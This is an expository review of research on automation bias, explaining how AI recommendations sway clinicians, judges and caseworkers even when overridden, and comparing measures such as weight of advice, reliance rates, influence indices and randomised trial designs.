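# Automation bias and the influence of AI advice on human decision-makers

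## What automation bias is, and why "the human disagreed" does not settle it

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. People show it when they act on a system's wrong advice or miss something because the system did not flag it. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. The same concern now arises in hospitals, courts and government offices, where an AI system may make a recommendation and a person makes the decision. This person, the reviewer, sees the AI's output and has formal authority over the outcome. A reviewer can override the system by recording a decision that differs from its recommendation, but an override does not necessarily show that the reviewer thought independently.

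Pathologists sometimes have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few of them. Suppose that a laboratory only tests samples with 20% or more, and that a pathologist working alone would have said 15%. An AI system suggests 40%. The pathologist rejects this as far too high and enters 25%. The pathologist has disagreed with the AI by a wide margin, but the sample now goes for testing, which would not have happened if the pathologist had never seen the AI's estimate.

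Those figures are invented, but the task has been tested in an experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports on 28 pathology experts who estimated tumour cell percentages once on their own and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but there was also a 7% automation bias rate, which counts correct first judgements that experts gave up for wrong AI advice. Counting overturned answers leaves out anchoring, the pull of a number seen first on a later judgement. A separate statistical model treated each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's own view and the AI's number. The AI's number carried a positive weight, which Aubreville interprets as moderate anchoring.

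The pathologist's 25% was not necessarily a mistake. If the true share was 35%, the advice moved the estimate closer to the truth and the test was worth running. Good advice should change minds, and a reviewer whom no advice could move would be useless in a different way. A change caused by the advice counts as automation bias only if the evidence did not justify it. We cannot tell from the pathologist's disagreement with the AI whether the advice changed the decision, or whether any change was justified.

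### Wrong advice, missing flags and complacency

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues did much of the early work on automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Here, the person checks what the system displays but not the underlying evidence, although the job requires checking both.

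The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error occurs when someone inappropriately follows the system's recommendation, such as when a writer accepts a spelling checker's wrong correction without opening a dictionary. An omission error occurs when someone fails to notice a problem because the system did not detect it, such as when a writer overlooks a misspelling because the spelling checker did not underline it.

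Omission errors are harder to guard against because the AI gives the person nothing to disagree with. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The group was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the 39% figure does not predict performance in an ordinary screening clinic. The comparison is still fairly clean, because the same readers judged the same images with and without the AI.

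Writers often confuse automation bias with the related problem of complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it has been reliable so far. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the exercise, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they did the work by hand. A complacent operator can go for months without making an error, as long as the system works. Automation bias occurs when someone making a decision gives a recommendation, or the absence of one, more weight than it deserves. Complacency can lead to this, particularly to omission errors, but people can also read a recommendation attentively and still trust it too much.

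### From the cockpit to the clinic

Early research on automation bias looked at aviation because cockpit computers had taken over much of the work of navigating, monitoring the engines and diagnosing faults, while pilots kept the authority to act. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so. Yet the same pilots said in interviews that they would not shut down an engine in response to such an alert, and would reduce its power to idle instead. An institution that asks its reviewers how they treat a system's advice may also get answers that are sensible but wrong.

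For some time, researchers studied complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Earlier work had treated automation bias as a special case of decision bias, a fault in how people weigh what they know. On the attention account, someone who follows bad advice may never have weighed the contrary evidence, because they paid it too little attention. Better reasoning might correct faulty weighing, but people cannot reason about evidence they barely took in.

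Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. A recent trial by Qazi and colleagues is consistent with the last claim but does not prove it. They gave suggestions from an AI language model to 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. For half of the physicians, the suggestions in three of the six cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that training did not remove the effect in this cohort, but not whether training reduced it.

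By 2012 the subject had a substantial medical literature, and Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of how often automation bias occurs, what strengthens or weakens it, and what might reduce it. The review noted that decision support can improve overall performance yet lead some users to abandon their own correct decisions. It found that people relied on the system less when they had more confidence in their own judgement, and more when they had more trust in the system. It also recorded the complaint, still current, that researchers define automation bias loosely and report incidents unsystematically. Research then extended to other settings, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) examined the ordering of medicines.

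*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives a common summary of the medical evidence: various measures can mitigate automation bias but none reliably removes it, and heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make it more likely. In the pathology experiment, however, Aubreville found that time pressure did not make outright automation bias more frequent, but it did appear to make the consequences worse, and the AI's number influenced the experts' estimates more. Counting only reversals would have missed these effects.

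### When reviewers take the wrong advice

The standard demonstration of automation bias with AI is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category. Radiologists use the BI-RADS scale to classify findings in breast images, and the category helps determine the next step in care. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

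| Radiologists | Number of readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In other words, the inexperienced readers got about two of the 12 misleading cases right, and the very experienced ones got between five and six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, but it had only five people, so the 45.5% is a rough figure. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the image look more worrying than it was. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway radiologists, especially junior ones. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America,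 which publishes the journal, he called it surprising that the suggestions also impaired highly experienced readers.

Sánchez regards this as the clearest experimental estimate available, but notes that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no real consequences. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but provides little evidence of how often it misleads them in a working clinic.

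Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how these radiologists would have rated the same images alone. Some of the gap between 80% and 20% presumably reflects help from the correct suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones. The accuracy figures also count all incorrect ratings alike. If an image's correct category is 2 (benign) and the suggestion is 4 (suspicious), a radiologist who copies the 4 and one who rejects it but settles on 3 are both counted as wrong. People usually cite the experiment as evidence that radiologists adopt wrong advice wholesale. That probably explains much of the effect, but some of it could come from radiologists who disagreed with the suggestion and still shifted their rating toward it.

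In a similar test, Morais, Godbole and colleagues showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, with mock-up overlays suggesting where to cut. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of their paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. So they could tell good overlays from bad to some extent, but they accepted wrong suggestions at a rate only about 16 percentage points lower than correct ones.

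The summary of that experiment puts the surgeons' overall accuracy at 65.4%. If that figure counts both accepting a correct suggestion and refusing a wrong one as accurate, the percentages fit a total of about 160 correct suggestions, of which the surgeons refused 37. They refused 28 of the wrong ones, so more than half of their refusals would have been of good advice. Still frames and a mock system cannot show how surgeons will behave in an operating theatre, but these figures are a reason not to treat a refusal as a sign of good judgement.

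### Four outcomes of advice

Advice can affect a reviewer in four ways. The simplest is adoption, where the reviewer takes the recommendation as their own decision. For example, the pathologist who would have said 15% sees the AI's estimate of 40% and enters 40%.

The opening example is a case of partial movement, in which the reviewer ends up at 25%, between their own view and the advice. Partial movement is easiest to recognise when the decision is a number, because one can then calculate what fraction of the distance to the advice the reviewer moved. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice.

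Many decisions have no midpoint. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a claim for a welfare benefit because of suspected fraud. The caseworker disagrees and approves the claim, but asks the claimant for three extra documents and schedules a check in six months. Without the recommendation, the caseworker would not have considered fraud. This is an override with residual influence. Residual influence is the difference between a decision that does not follow the advice and the decision the reviewer would have made without the advice. The pathologist's 25% also fits this definition, but the influence on the caseworker is harder to detect because the decision itself went entirely against the advice and only the conditions attached to it were affected.

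The last possibility is that the person moves away from the advice. A pathologist who distrusts the system might estimate 15% on their own, then enter 10% after the system suggests 40%. Here too the advice has changed the decision, but in the opposite direction to the one its designers intended.

An institution's override log typically records the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's final decision and whether the two match. Adoption is easy to see in such a log because the two entries are the same, but the match does not show that the advice caused the decision, since the reviewer might have reached the same answer alone. The other three outcomes all appear as overrides. So does the case people usually have in mind when they speak of human oversight, in which the reviewer considers the advice, finds it unpersuasive and records what they would have recorded anyway. If the AI suggested 40%,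 final entries of 25%, 10% and 15% would all be logged as overrides, although only the 15% entry is free of the AI's influence. The 10% entry would look the most independent because it is furthest from the recommendation.

Logs have two further gaps. When the decision is a number, someone has to choose how far it must differ from the advice to count as an override. If the log treats anything within five points as agreement, a pathologist who moves from 15% to 36% appears to have accepted the advice, but under a stricter rule the same pathologist appears to have rejected it. Logs may also contain no trace of omission errors, because if the system raises no flag and the reviewer therefore misses a problem, there was no recommendation to override.

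The overall override rate has these problems and others. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers are accepting the AI's advice without scrutiny, but Sánchez lists other explanations that fit equally well: an accurate model, a simple mix of cases, a well-tuned alert threshold, or a workflow that gives clinicians no real opportunity to disagree. A high rate may come from vigilant reviewers, or from tired ones who dismiss alerts out of habit. Sánchez still recommends that hospitals study the rate, but alongside clinical audits rather than as a standalone measure of performance.

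An audit can establish whether the final decisions were good. To find out whether the advice influenced them, auditors also need to know what the reviewer would have decided without it. The pathology experiment could estimate this because each expert had also done the task without the AI. A log that begins when the recommendation appears doesn't record the reviewer's unaided judgment, and nobody can reconstruct that judgment afterwards from the override.

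## How influence is measured when the advice is not followed

To measure the influence of advice, we have to compare the actual decision with the one the reviewer would have made without the advice, which nobody observes. A doctor who has seen an AI's suggested diagnosis can no longer judge the case without having seen it, and a colleague who judges it without the AI is a different doctor. Every measure of influence therefore relies on a substitute for the unobserved decision.

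*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) classifies decisions by what the reviewer would do with and without the advice. An "always aligned" decision matches the AI's recommendation whether or not the reviewer sees it, and a "never aligned" decision differs from it either way. A "yielding" decision matches only if the reviewer sees the recommendation, and a "contrarian" one matches only if they don't. A match in an override log could therefore be always aligned or yielding, and an override could be never aligned or contrarian. The classification also misses influence that leaves the decision unchanged. If a caseworker would approve a benefit claim in any case, but adds a check because of the AI's fraud warning, the decision counts as never aligned.

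Researchers have three main ways to estimate what a person would have decided without that particular advice. They can ask the same person for an answer before and after the advice, show the advice in some randomly chosen cases and withhold it in others, or give everyone advice but randomly vary what it says.

### Before-and-after judgements

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them asked for an answer both before and after the advice. The method is older than research on AI advice. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor system, and Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, credit it to Sniezek and Buckley. A "judge", meaning anyone who has to decide, estimates an unknown quantity, receives an advisor's independent estimate,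 and then gives a final estimate. Harvey and Fischer, and later Yaniv, expressed the judge's use of the advice as a fraction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor plans to prescribe 10 mg of a drug, an AI system recommends 20 mg, and the doctor prescribes 13 mg. The hospital's log lists the recommendation as "not followed". But the weight of advice is (13 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.3, and the patient receives a dose 30% higher than the doctor first planned.

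A weight of 0 means that the doctor kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the advice. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. If the AI also recommends 10 mg, no weight can be calculated, although the agreement may have made the doctor more confident or less inclined to check. Advice close to the first estimate can inflate the weight. If the AI recommends 11 mg and the doctor prescribes 13 mg, the weight is 3, although the doctor has changed the dose by the same 3 mg as before.

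Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 can also be meaningful. If the advice is 20 mg, a doctor who goes from 10 mg to 24 mg has a weight of 1.4, and one who goes from 10 mg to 8 mg has a weight of −0.2. If researchers round these weights to 1 and 0, the first doctor appears to have adopted the advice and the second appears to have ignored it. Some versions of the formula also drop the minus signs, including the one that *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) gives in its summary of existing measures. With that version, a doctor who moves away from the advice to 8 mg gets the same weight, 0.2, as one who moves towards it to 12 mg.

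The weight measures how far someone moved toward the advice, but not whether that was the right amount. Bednarik and Schultze work out the ideal weight for a simple case, in which the judge and the advisor make independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low. The ideal weight is then the judge's error variance (the average squared error) divided by the sum of the two error variances. If the judge's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the ideal weight is 0.75. If they are equally accurate, it is 0.5, so by this standard a doctor who is as accurate as the AI and gives its advice a weight of 0.3 has moved too little.

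Recording a first answer may itself change the second, which would be a more basic problem with the method. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings with the image. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's findings and could revise. This second group agreed with the AI less, whether or not it was right, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

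This was a small group, and earlier experiments with laypeople had given mixed results. Still, the finding suggests that a before-and-after experiment can understate how much the same advice would sway a reviewer who sees it straight away. The method can also overstate the AI's influence. People sometimes change an answer just because they have taken a second look, and unless a comparison group also looks twice without advice, those changes are counted as the AI's influence.

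### Switching to right and wrong advice

The weight of advice is of little use for yes-or-no decisions, where there is nothing between keeping an answer and switching. It also takes no account of whether a change was for the better. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures for such decisions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong:

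RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

The table below gives invented results for a reviewer who made 100 yes-or-no decisions.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
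| Right | Right | Right | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |

In 20 cases, the reviewer was initially wrong and the AI was right. The reviewer switched to the AI's answer in 6 of them, so RAIR is 30%. In another 12 cases, the reviewer was initially right and the AI was wrong. The reviewer kept their answer in 9 of them, so RSR is 75%.

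Either figure can mislead on its own. Someone who always ignores the AI has a perfect RSR of 100% but a RAIR of 0%, and someone who always copies it has the reverse. This reviewer's RSR of 75% means they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 25% of the time. They gave up a wrong answer for correct advice 30% of the time, so they were only slightly more likely to switch to correct advice than to wrong advice.

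Something similar happened in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Among participants who saw only the AI's answer, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. An RSR of 72% means that participants switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants may have switched to the AI's answer in a little under a third of disagreements, regardless of who was right.

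A second group also saw highlights on the words that contributed most to the AI's answer. Their RAIR was 39% and their RSR was 69%, so they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, although the increase in RAIR was of borderline statistical significance.

Both measures exclude cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice, which make up 68 of the 100 in the table. Schemmer and colleagues left them out because, if the person and the AI give the same answer throughout, the data can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human's. For the reviewer in the table, this is 9 switches out of 32 disagreements, or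 28%.

The exclusion is reasonable, but these measures often use only a small part of the data as a result. They also require someone to know the right answer. Because they count only complete switches, they still miss the caseworker who keeps the same answer but attaches new conditions to it.

### Why the agreement rate is not enough

The reviewer in the table agreed with the AI in 77 of 100 cases after seeing its advice. They had already chosen the AI's answer in 68 of those cases before seeing the advice, and switched to it in the other 9. A second reviewer might agree with the AI in 77 cases from the start and never change an answer. Both would have an agreement rate of 77%, although the advice changed only the first reviewer's decisions.

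Some measures of over-reliance have the same problem. According to Raees and Papangelis, 10 of their 22 studies used what they call the traditional view, which counts a case as over-reliance if the AI is wrong and the person's final answer is wrong too. This gives 15 cases of over-reliance in the invented table, but the advice misled the reviewer in only three. The reviewer had made the mistake alone in the other 12.

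Campagner and colleagues tested direct measures of influence on four medical studies. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the samples they describe add up to 314 people. In all four studies, the clinicians answered, saw advice from an AI system (often a simulated one), and answered again. The researchers calculated how often clinicians switched to the AI's answer. They also calculated an "influence index", which is the agreement between the clinicians' final answers and the AI's, minus the agreement between their first answers and the AI's. They adjusted both agreement figures for matches expected by chance.

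| Task | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Switched to the AI's answer | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

Endoscopy had the highest agreement with the AI, at 81%, but 74 of those 81 percentage points came from cases where the clinicians' initial answers already matched the AI's. The orthopaedists who read the X-rays agreed with the AI less often but changed their answers to match it far more often. Ranking the four systems' influence by agreement would put endoscopy first, even though its index was less than half that of the X-ray system.

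The X-ray readers changed 24% of their answers in total. Each answer was either fracture or no fracture, so any change that did not move a reader to the AI's answer must have moved the reader away from it. These contrarian changes made up about 5% of the readings, which is only about four, since seven people read 12 images each. But an override log would have listed them as independent disagreement.

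The pooled MRI index of 0.00 is weak evidence that the advice had no effect. When the researchers divided the same radiologists by expertise, confidence or skill, every subgroup had a positive index, ranging from 0.03 to 0.18, and it is hard to see how the index could then be zero for the whole group. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each video a second time with the AI's markings on it, so some of the improvement may have come from the second viewing.

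Campagner and colleagues also count changes in confidence as influence, which lets them include cases where the answer stayed the same. For example, they count it as a good response when a clinician who is right becomes more confident after the AI agrees. They then compare the rate of good responses with the rate expected by chance to get a score they call appropriate influence. The score was −0.05 across the four studies, slightly worse than chance, and −0.59 for MRI.

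However, their estimate of chance assumes that confidence always goes up or down. The score therefore falls when a radiologist is right, sees that the AI agrees and remains just as confident. The MRI radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw any advice, so such cases may explain part of their poor result.

### Showing the advice at random

Researchers can show the AI's advice in a random selection of cases and withhold it in the rest, which avoids asking reviewers for a first answer. Reviewers then see the advice as they would in ordinary work. The system can still record what it would have recommended in the other cases. If reviewers match the recommendation in 77% of cases when they see it and 68% when they don't, seeing it raised agreement by nine percentage points.

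This average doesn't identify which decisions changed. Nine points could mean that 9% of decisions were yielding and none were contrarian, or that 14% were yielding and 5% contrarian. To estimate how the advice affects the quality of yielding decisions, Wang and Baiocchi have to assume there are no contrarian ones.

This method lets researchers compare anything they record, not only whether the answer matched the advice. In the benefits example, they could compare how often caseworkers ask for extra documents with and without the AI's recommendation. They would need to include all claims, not only overrides. The advice affects which claims end up as overrides, so that group would not be comparable to the claims decided without advice.

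*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an effect that an agreement rate would miss. In one of its experiments, the researchers analysed responses from 310 people in the United States, who were asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them. Those randomly given the option of consulting an AI were less willing to say that they did not know, even when the AI's advice was wrong. Comparing their answers with the AI's would not show that some of these people would otherwise have given no answer.

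Showing advice in randomly chosen cases works best if advice on one case doesn't affect the decision in the next, which is doubtful when the same person decides both. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial that Imai and colleagues ran with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decided whether to release arrested people before trial, and saw a computed risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore the scores, or might start guessing them in the cases where they aren't shown. As a result, the unaided decisions might not show what the judge would do in a court that had never used the scores, or the aided decisions might not show what would happen if the court always used them.

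Raji and Liu model three ways a trial's design could change judges' willingness to follow advice. Judges may follow it more when they see it more often, less when it labels so many people high-risk that judges cannot act on every warning, and less when they see it make mistakes. Experimenters affect all three when they choose how often to show the advice, where to set the threshold for a warning and which model to use. Imai and colleagues tested whether the scores in some cases affected decisions in others and found no evidence of it, but according to Wang and Baiocchi, Imai and colleagues acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

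### How the effects build up

One solution is to randomise reviewers instead of cases, so that some always see the advice and others never do. Wang and Baiocchi found that 124 of the 274 trials they reviewed randomised individual reviewers. This design gives a fair estimate of what they call the global effect, the difference in outcomes between always having the advice and never having it. But the global effect combines a reviewer's first reaction to the advice with any changes that develop over months of use.

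Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of advice in two. The immediate effect is the change in a reviewer's decisions when they see advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the further difference between a reviewer who has had advice on every case so far and one who is seeing it for the first time now. They add a skilling effect, which compares a reviewer who has just lost the advice after long use with one who never had it. If the skilling effect is negative, the reviewer has become worse at working alone.

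In an invented example based on one of their models, an AI is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task. Seeing its advice makes a reviewer 10 percentage points more likely to match it at first, and 30 points more likely after long use. If reviewers defer equally to its right and wrong answers, every 10 points of extra agreement add 8 points of accuracy and remove 2, so accuracy rises by 6 points at first and eventually by 18. A long trial that shows the advice in a random half of cases gives reviewers only half the exposure, so it would find a gain of about 12 points. That overstates the gain for a new user and understates it for a hospital that uses the system on every patient.

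Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all of these effects. Some reviewers always receive advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it at staggered times. Comparing reviewers who have just started receiving advice with those who have always had it gives the habituation effect. Comparing those who have just lost it with those who never had it gives the skilling effect.

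The paper contains theory and simulations but no new experiment on people. In simulations of growing deference to the AI, the design needed a minimum number of reviewers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation. That number was about 175 if past exposure had a strong effect and about 3,700 if the effect was weak. The median trial in the paper's review had 89 reviewers, and only 51 of the 274 trials (18.6%) had examined the effects of repeated exposure.

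### Varying what the advice says

Comparing judgements before and after advice and showing advice at random both compare advice with no advice, so they mix the effect of the advice's content with the effect of receiving any advice. To separate these effects, researchers have to randomly assign different advice about the same case to different reviewers.

Suppose that radiologists working alone call back 30% of a set of patients for more tests. They call back 50% when an AI labels the images suspicious, and 40% when it labels the same images normal. The gap of 10 points between the two advised groups comes from the content of the advice. But even the radiologists who saw "normal" called back more patients than those who saw nothing, and a reassuring label can hardly be the reason. Perhaps they were more cautious because they knew that someone would compare their answers with the AI's. A trial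 that only compared "suspicious" with no advice would have attributed the whole 20-point rise to the label. (To find out whether the radiologists also became better at telling cancers from harmless findings, researchers would need signal detection analysis.)

The same approach can reveal residual influence in decisions recorded as overrides. Suppose two randomly assigned groups of pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the same samples. The AI's figure is 40% for one group and 10% for the other. Every pathologist rejects the figure, but the first group's estimates average 25% and the second group's average 16%. The advice differed by 30 points and the average estimates by 9, so the content of the advice had an average weight of 0.3. The pathologists did not have to record an estimate before seeing the advice, so doing so could not have affected their final estimates. Anthropic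 used this kind of random assignment in a study that varied which way an AI's analysis leaned.

However, without a third group that receives no advice, this design cannot show how far either group ended up from its unaided judgement. It also gives only an average, so if some pathologists move towards the AI's figure and others move away from it, these shifts can cancel out. At least one group also has to receive advice that the researchers know is worse, which would be hard to justify with real patients or defendants. Most such experiments therefore have to use staged or past cases, where reviewers know that their mistakes won't harm anyone.

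## Moving part of the way: anchoring and the discounting of advice

When people estimate a quantity, receive advice and then estimate again, they typically move about 30% of the way towards the advice, according to earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues' paper on the pathology experiment. If the adviser is as accurate as they are, they should move 50% of the way. People who move only 30% in that case give their own opinion too much weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

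Anchoring works in the other direction, because a number people have already seen can pull their later estimates towards it even if it carries no information. The blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) recounts the best-known demonstration. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 to stop at 10 or 65. After spinning it, they asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked for an estimate. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and people who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

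The two anchors differed by 55 points and the estimates by 20, so the wheel had a weight of about 0.36 when it should have had a weight of 0. A meaningless number moved these people about as much as advice usually does, although the comparison is rough because they had no first estimate of their own. In other experiments, people adjusted their estimates towards advice even after the researchers had told them it was useless. The same reviewer can therefore give too much weight to worthless advice and too little to excellent advice.

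Anchoring and discounting may also be related. In a before-and-after experiment, people make their own estimate before they see the advice, and that estimate could act as an anchor that keeps their final answer close to it. A reviewer who sees the AI's number straight away has no earlier estimate to limit its influence. This would fit the experiment with veterinary radiologists, who agreed with the AI less when they had recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing its findings.

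### Two accounts of anchoring

The pathologist in the earlier example would have estimated 15% tumour cells, but saw the AI's figure of 40% and entered 25%. According to the insufficient-adjustment account, the pathologist starts at 40%, decides that this is too high and works downwards, checking at each step whether the new figure seems plausible. If any figure from 10% to 25% would seem plausible, the pathologist stops at 25%, the plausible figure closest to the AI's.

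According to the selective-accessibility account, the anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. To judge whether 40% could be right, the pathologist looks for signs that it is, such as a dense patch of tumour cells. After rejecting 40%, the pathologist still has the dense patch in mind when making an estimate, and thinks less about the areas with hardly any tumour cells.

If people adjust too little because they stop too soon, hurrying them should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants, having published their hypotheses and methods in advance. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was about half or twice the true length. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after the high hints than after the low ones. Some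 participants had a two-minute time limit and finished in about half the time the others took. Their estimates differed by 1,629 km between high and low hints, compared with about 1,507 km for the others, but the two gaps were not significantly different statistically.

None of the four studies found that time pressure strengthened anchoring. However, two of them used unusual ways of answering, and anchoring largely disappeared in those two, so they provide little evidence about what strengthens it. In the river study, people with the time limit also did not report feeling more hurried than the others. Röseler and colleagues propose discarding the current insufficient-adjustment model, but they still think some other model of adjustment is the most promising explanation. They think earlier work has already refuted selective accessibility.

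Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a set of experiments with 1,968 people, found that anchors had a stronger effect under heavier mental load, and that the overall pattern fitted adjustment better than selective accessibility. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked eye movements during estimation tasks and concluded that both processes operate. Because the mechanism is unsettled, a hospital cannot assume that giving reviewers more time would remove the influence of the AI's number.

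The effect itself is better established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology and remains large after correction for publication bias. But the effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to be accurate. The meta-analysis likewise found less anchoring when the anchor was less informative about the right answer. This suggests that people treat an anchor partly as information, which is sensible when the anchor is a real recommendation.

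### Drug doses in intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but nobody knows the best dose of either for a particular patient. Sepsis is therefore a good setting for measuring how much advice changes the doses doctors choose, though it is hard to tell whether the changes are improvements.

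Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both drugs for 16 patients described on a computer. For some patients, the doctors received no advice. For others, they saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the doses that an AI system suggested, or the AI's doses with an explanation listing the patient data that mattered most. The researchers compared the prescriptions made with advice to those that other doctors made for the same patient without it.

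*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setting. In a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 doctors each treated six patients. For each patient, they chose doses of two drugs, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were unsafe, with an extremely high or low dose of one or both drugs.

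| Setting | Advice | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer cases | Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Computer cases | AI | 90 | 0.05 |
| Computer cases | AI with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |
| Simulated ward | Safe AI advice | 80 | 0.01 |
| Simulated ward | Unsafe AI advice | 40 | 0.08 |

In the computer cases, the AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, with or without an explanation, but seeing other doctors' doses did not. This does not show that doctors prefer machines to colleagues, because the colleagues' doses were real prescriptions that differed from the AI's, and following the two kinds of advice would have meant changes of different sizes. The researchers also counted differences in either direction as positive, so ordinary variation between doctors probably accounts for part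 of every figure in those rows.

The explanations did not measurably increase the AI's influence. Doctors rated them not very useful, around 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but a doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that asking clinicians whether an explanation helped is a doubtful way to find out whether it affected them.

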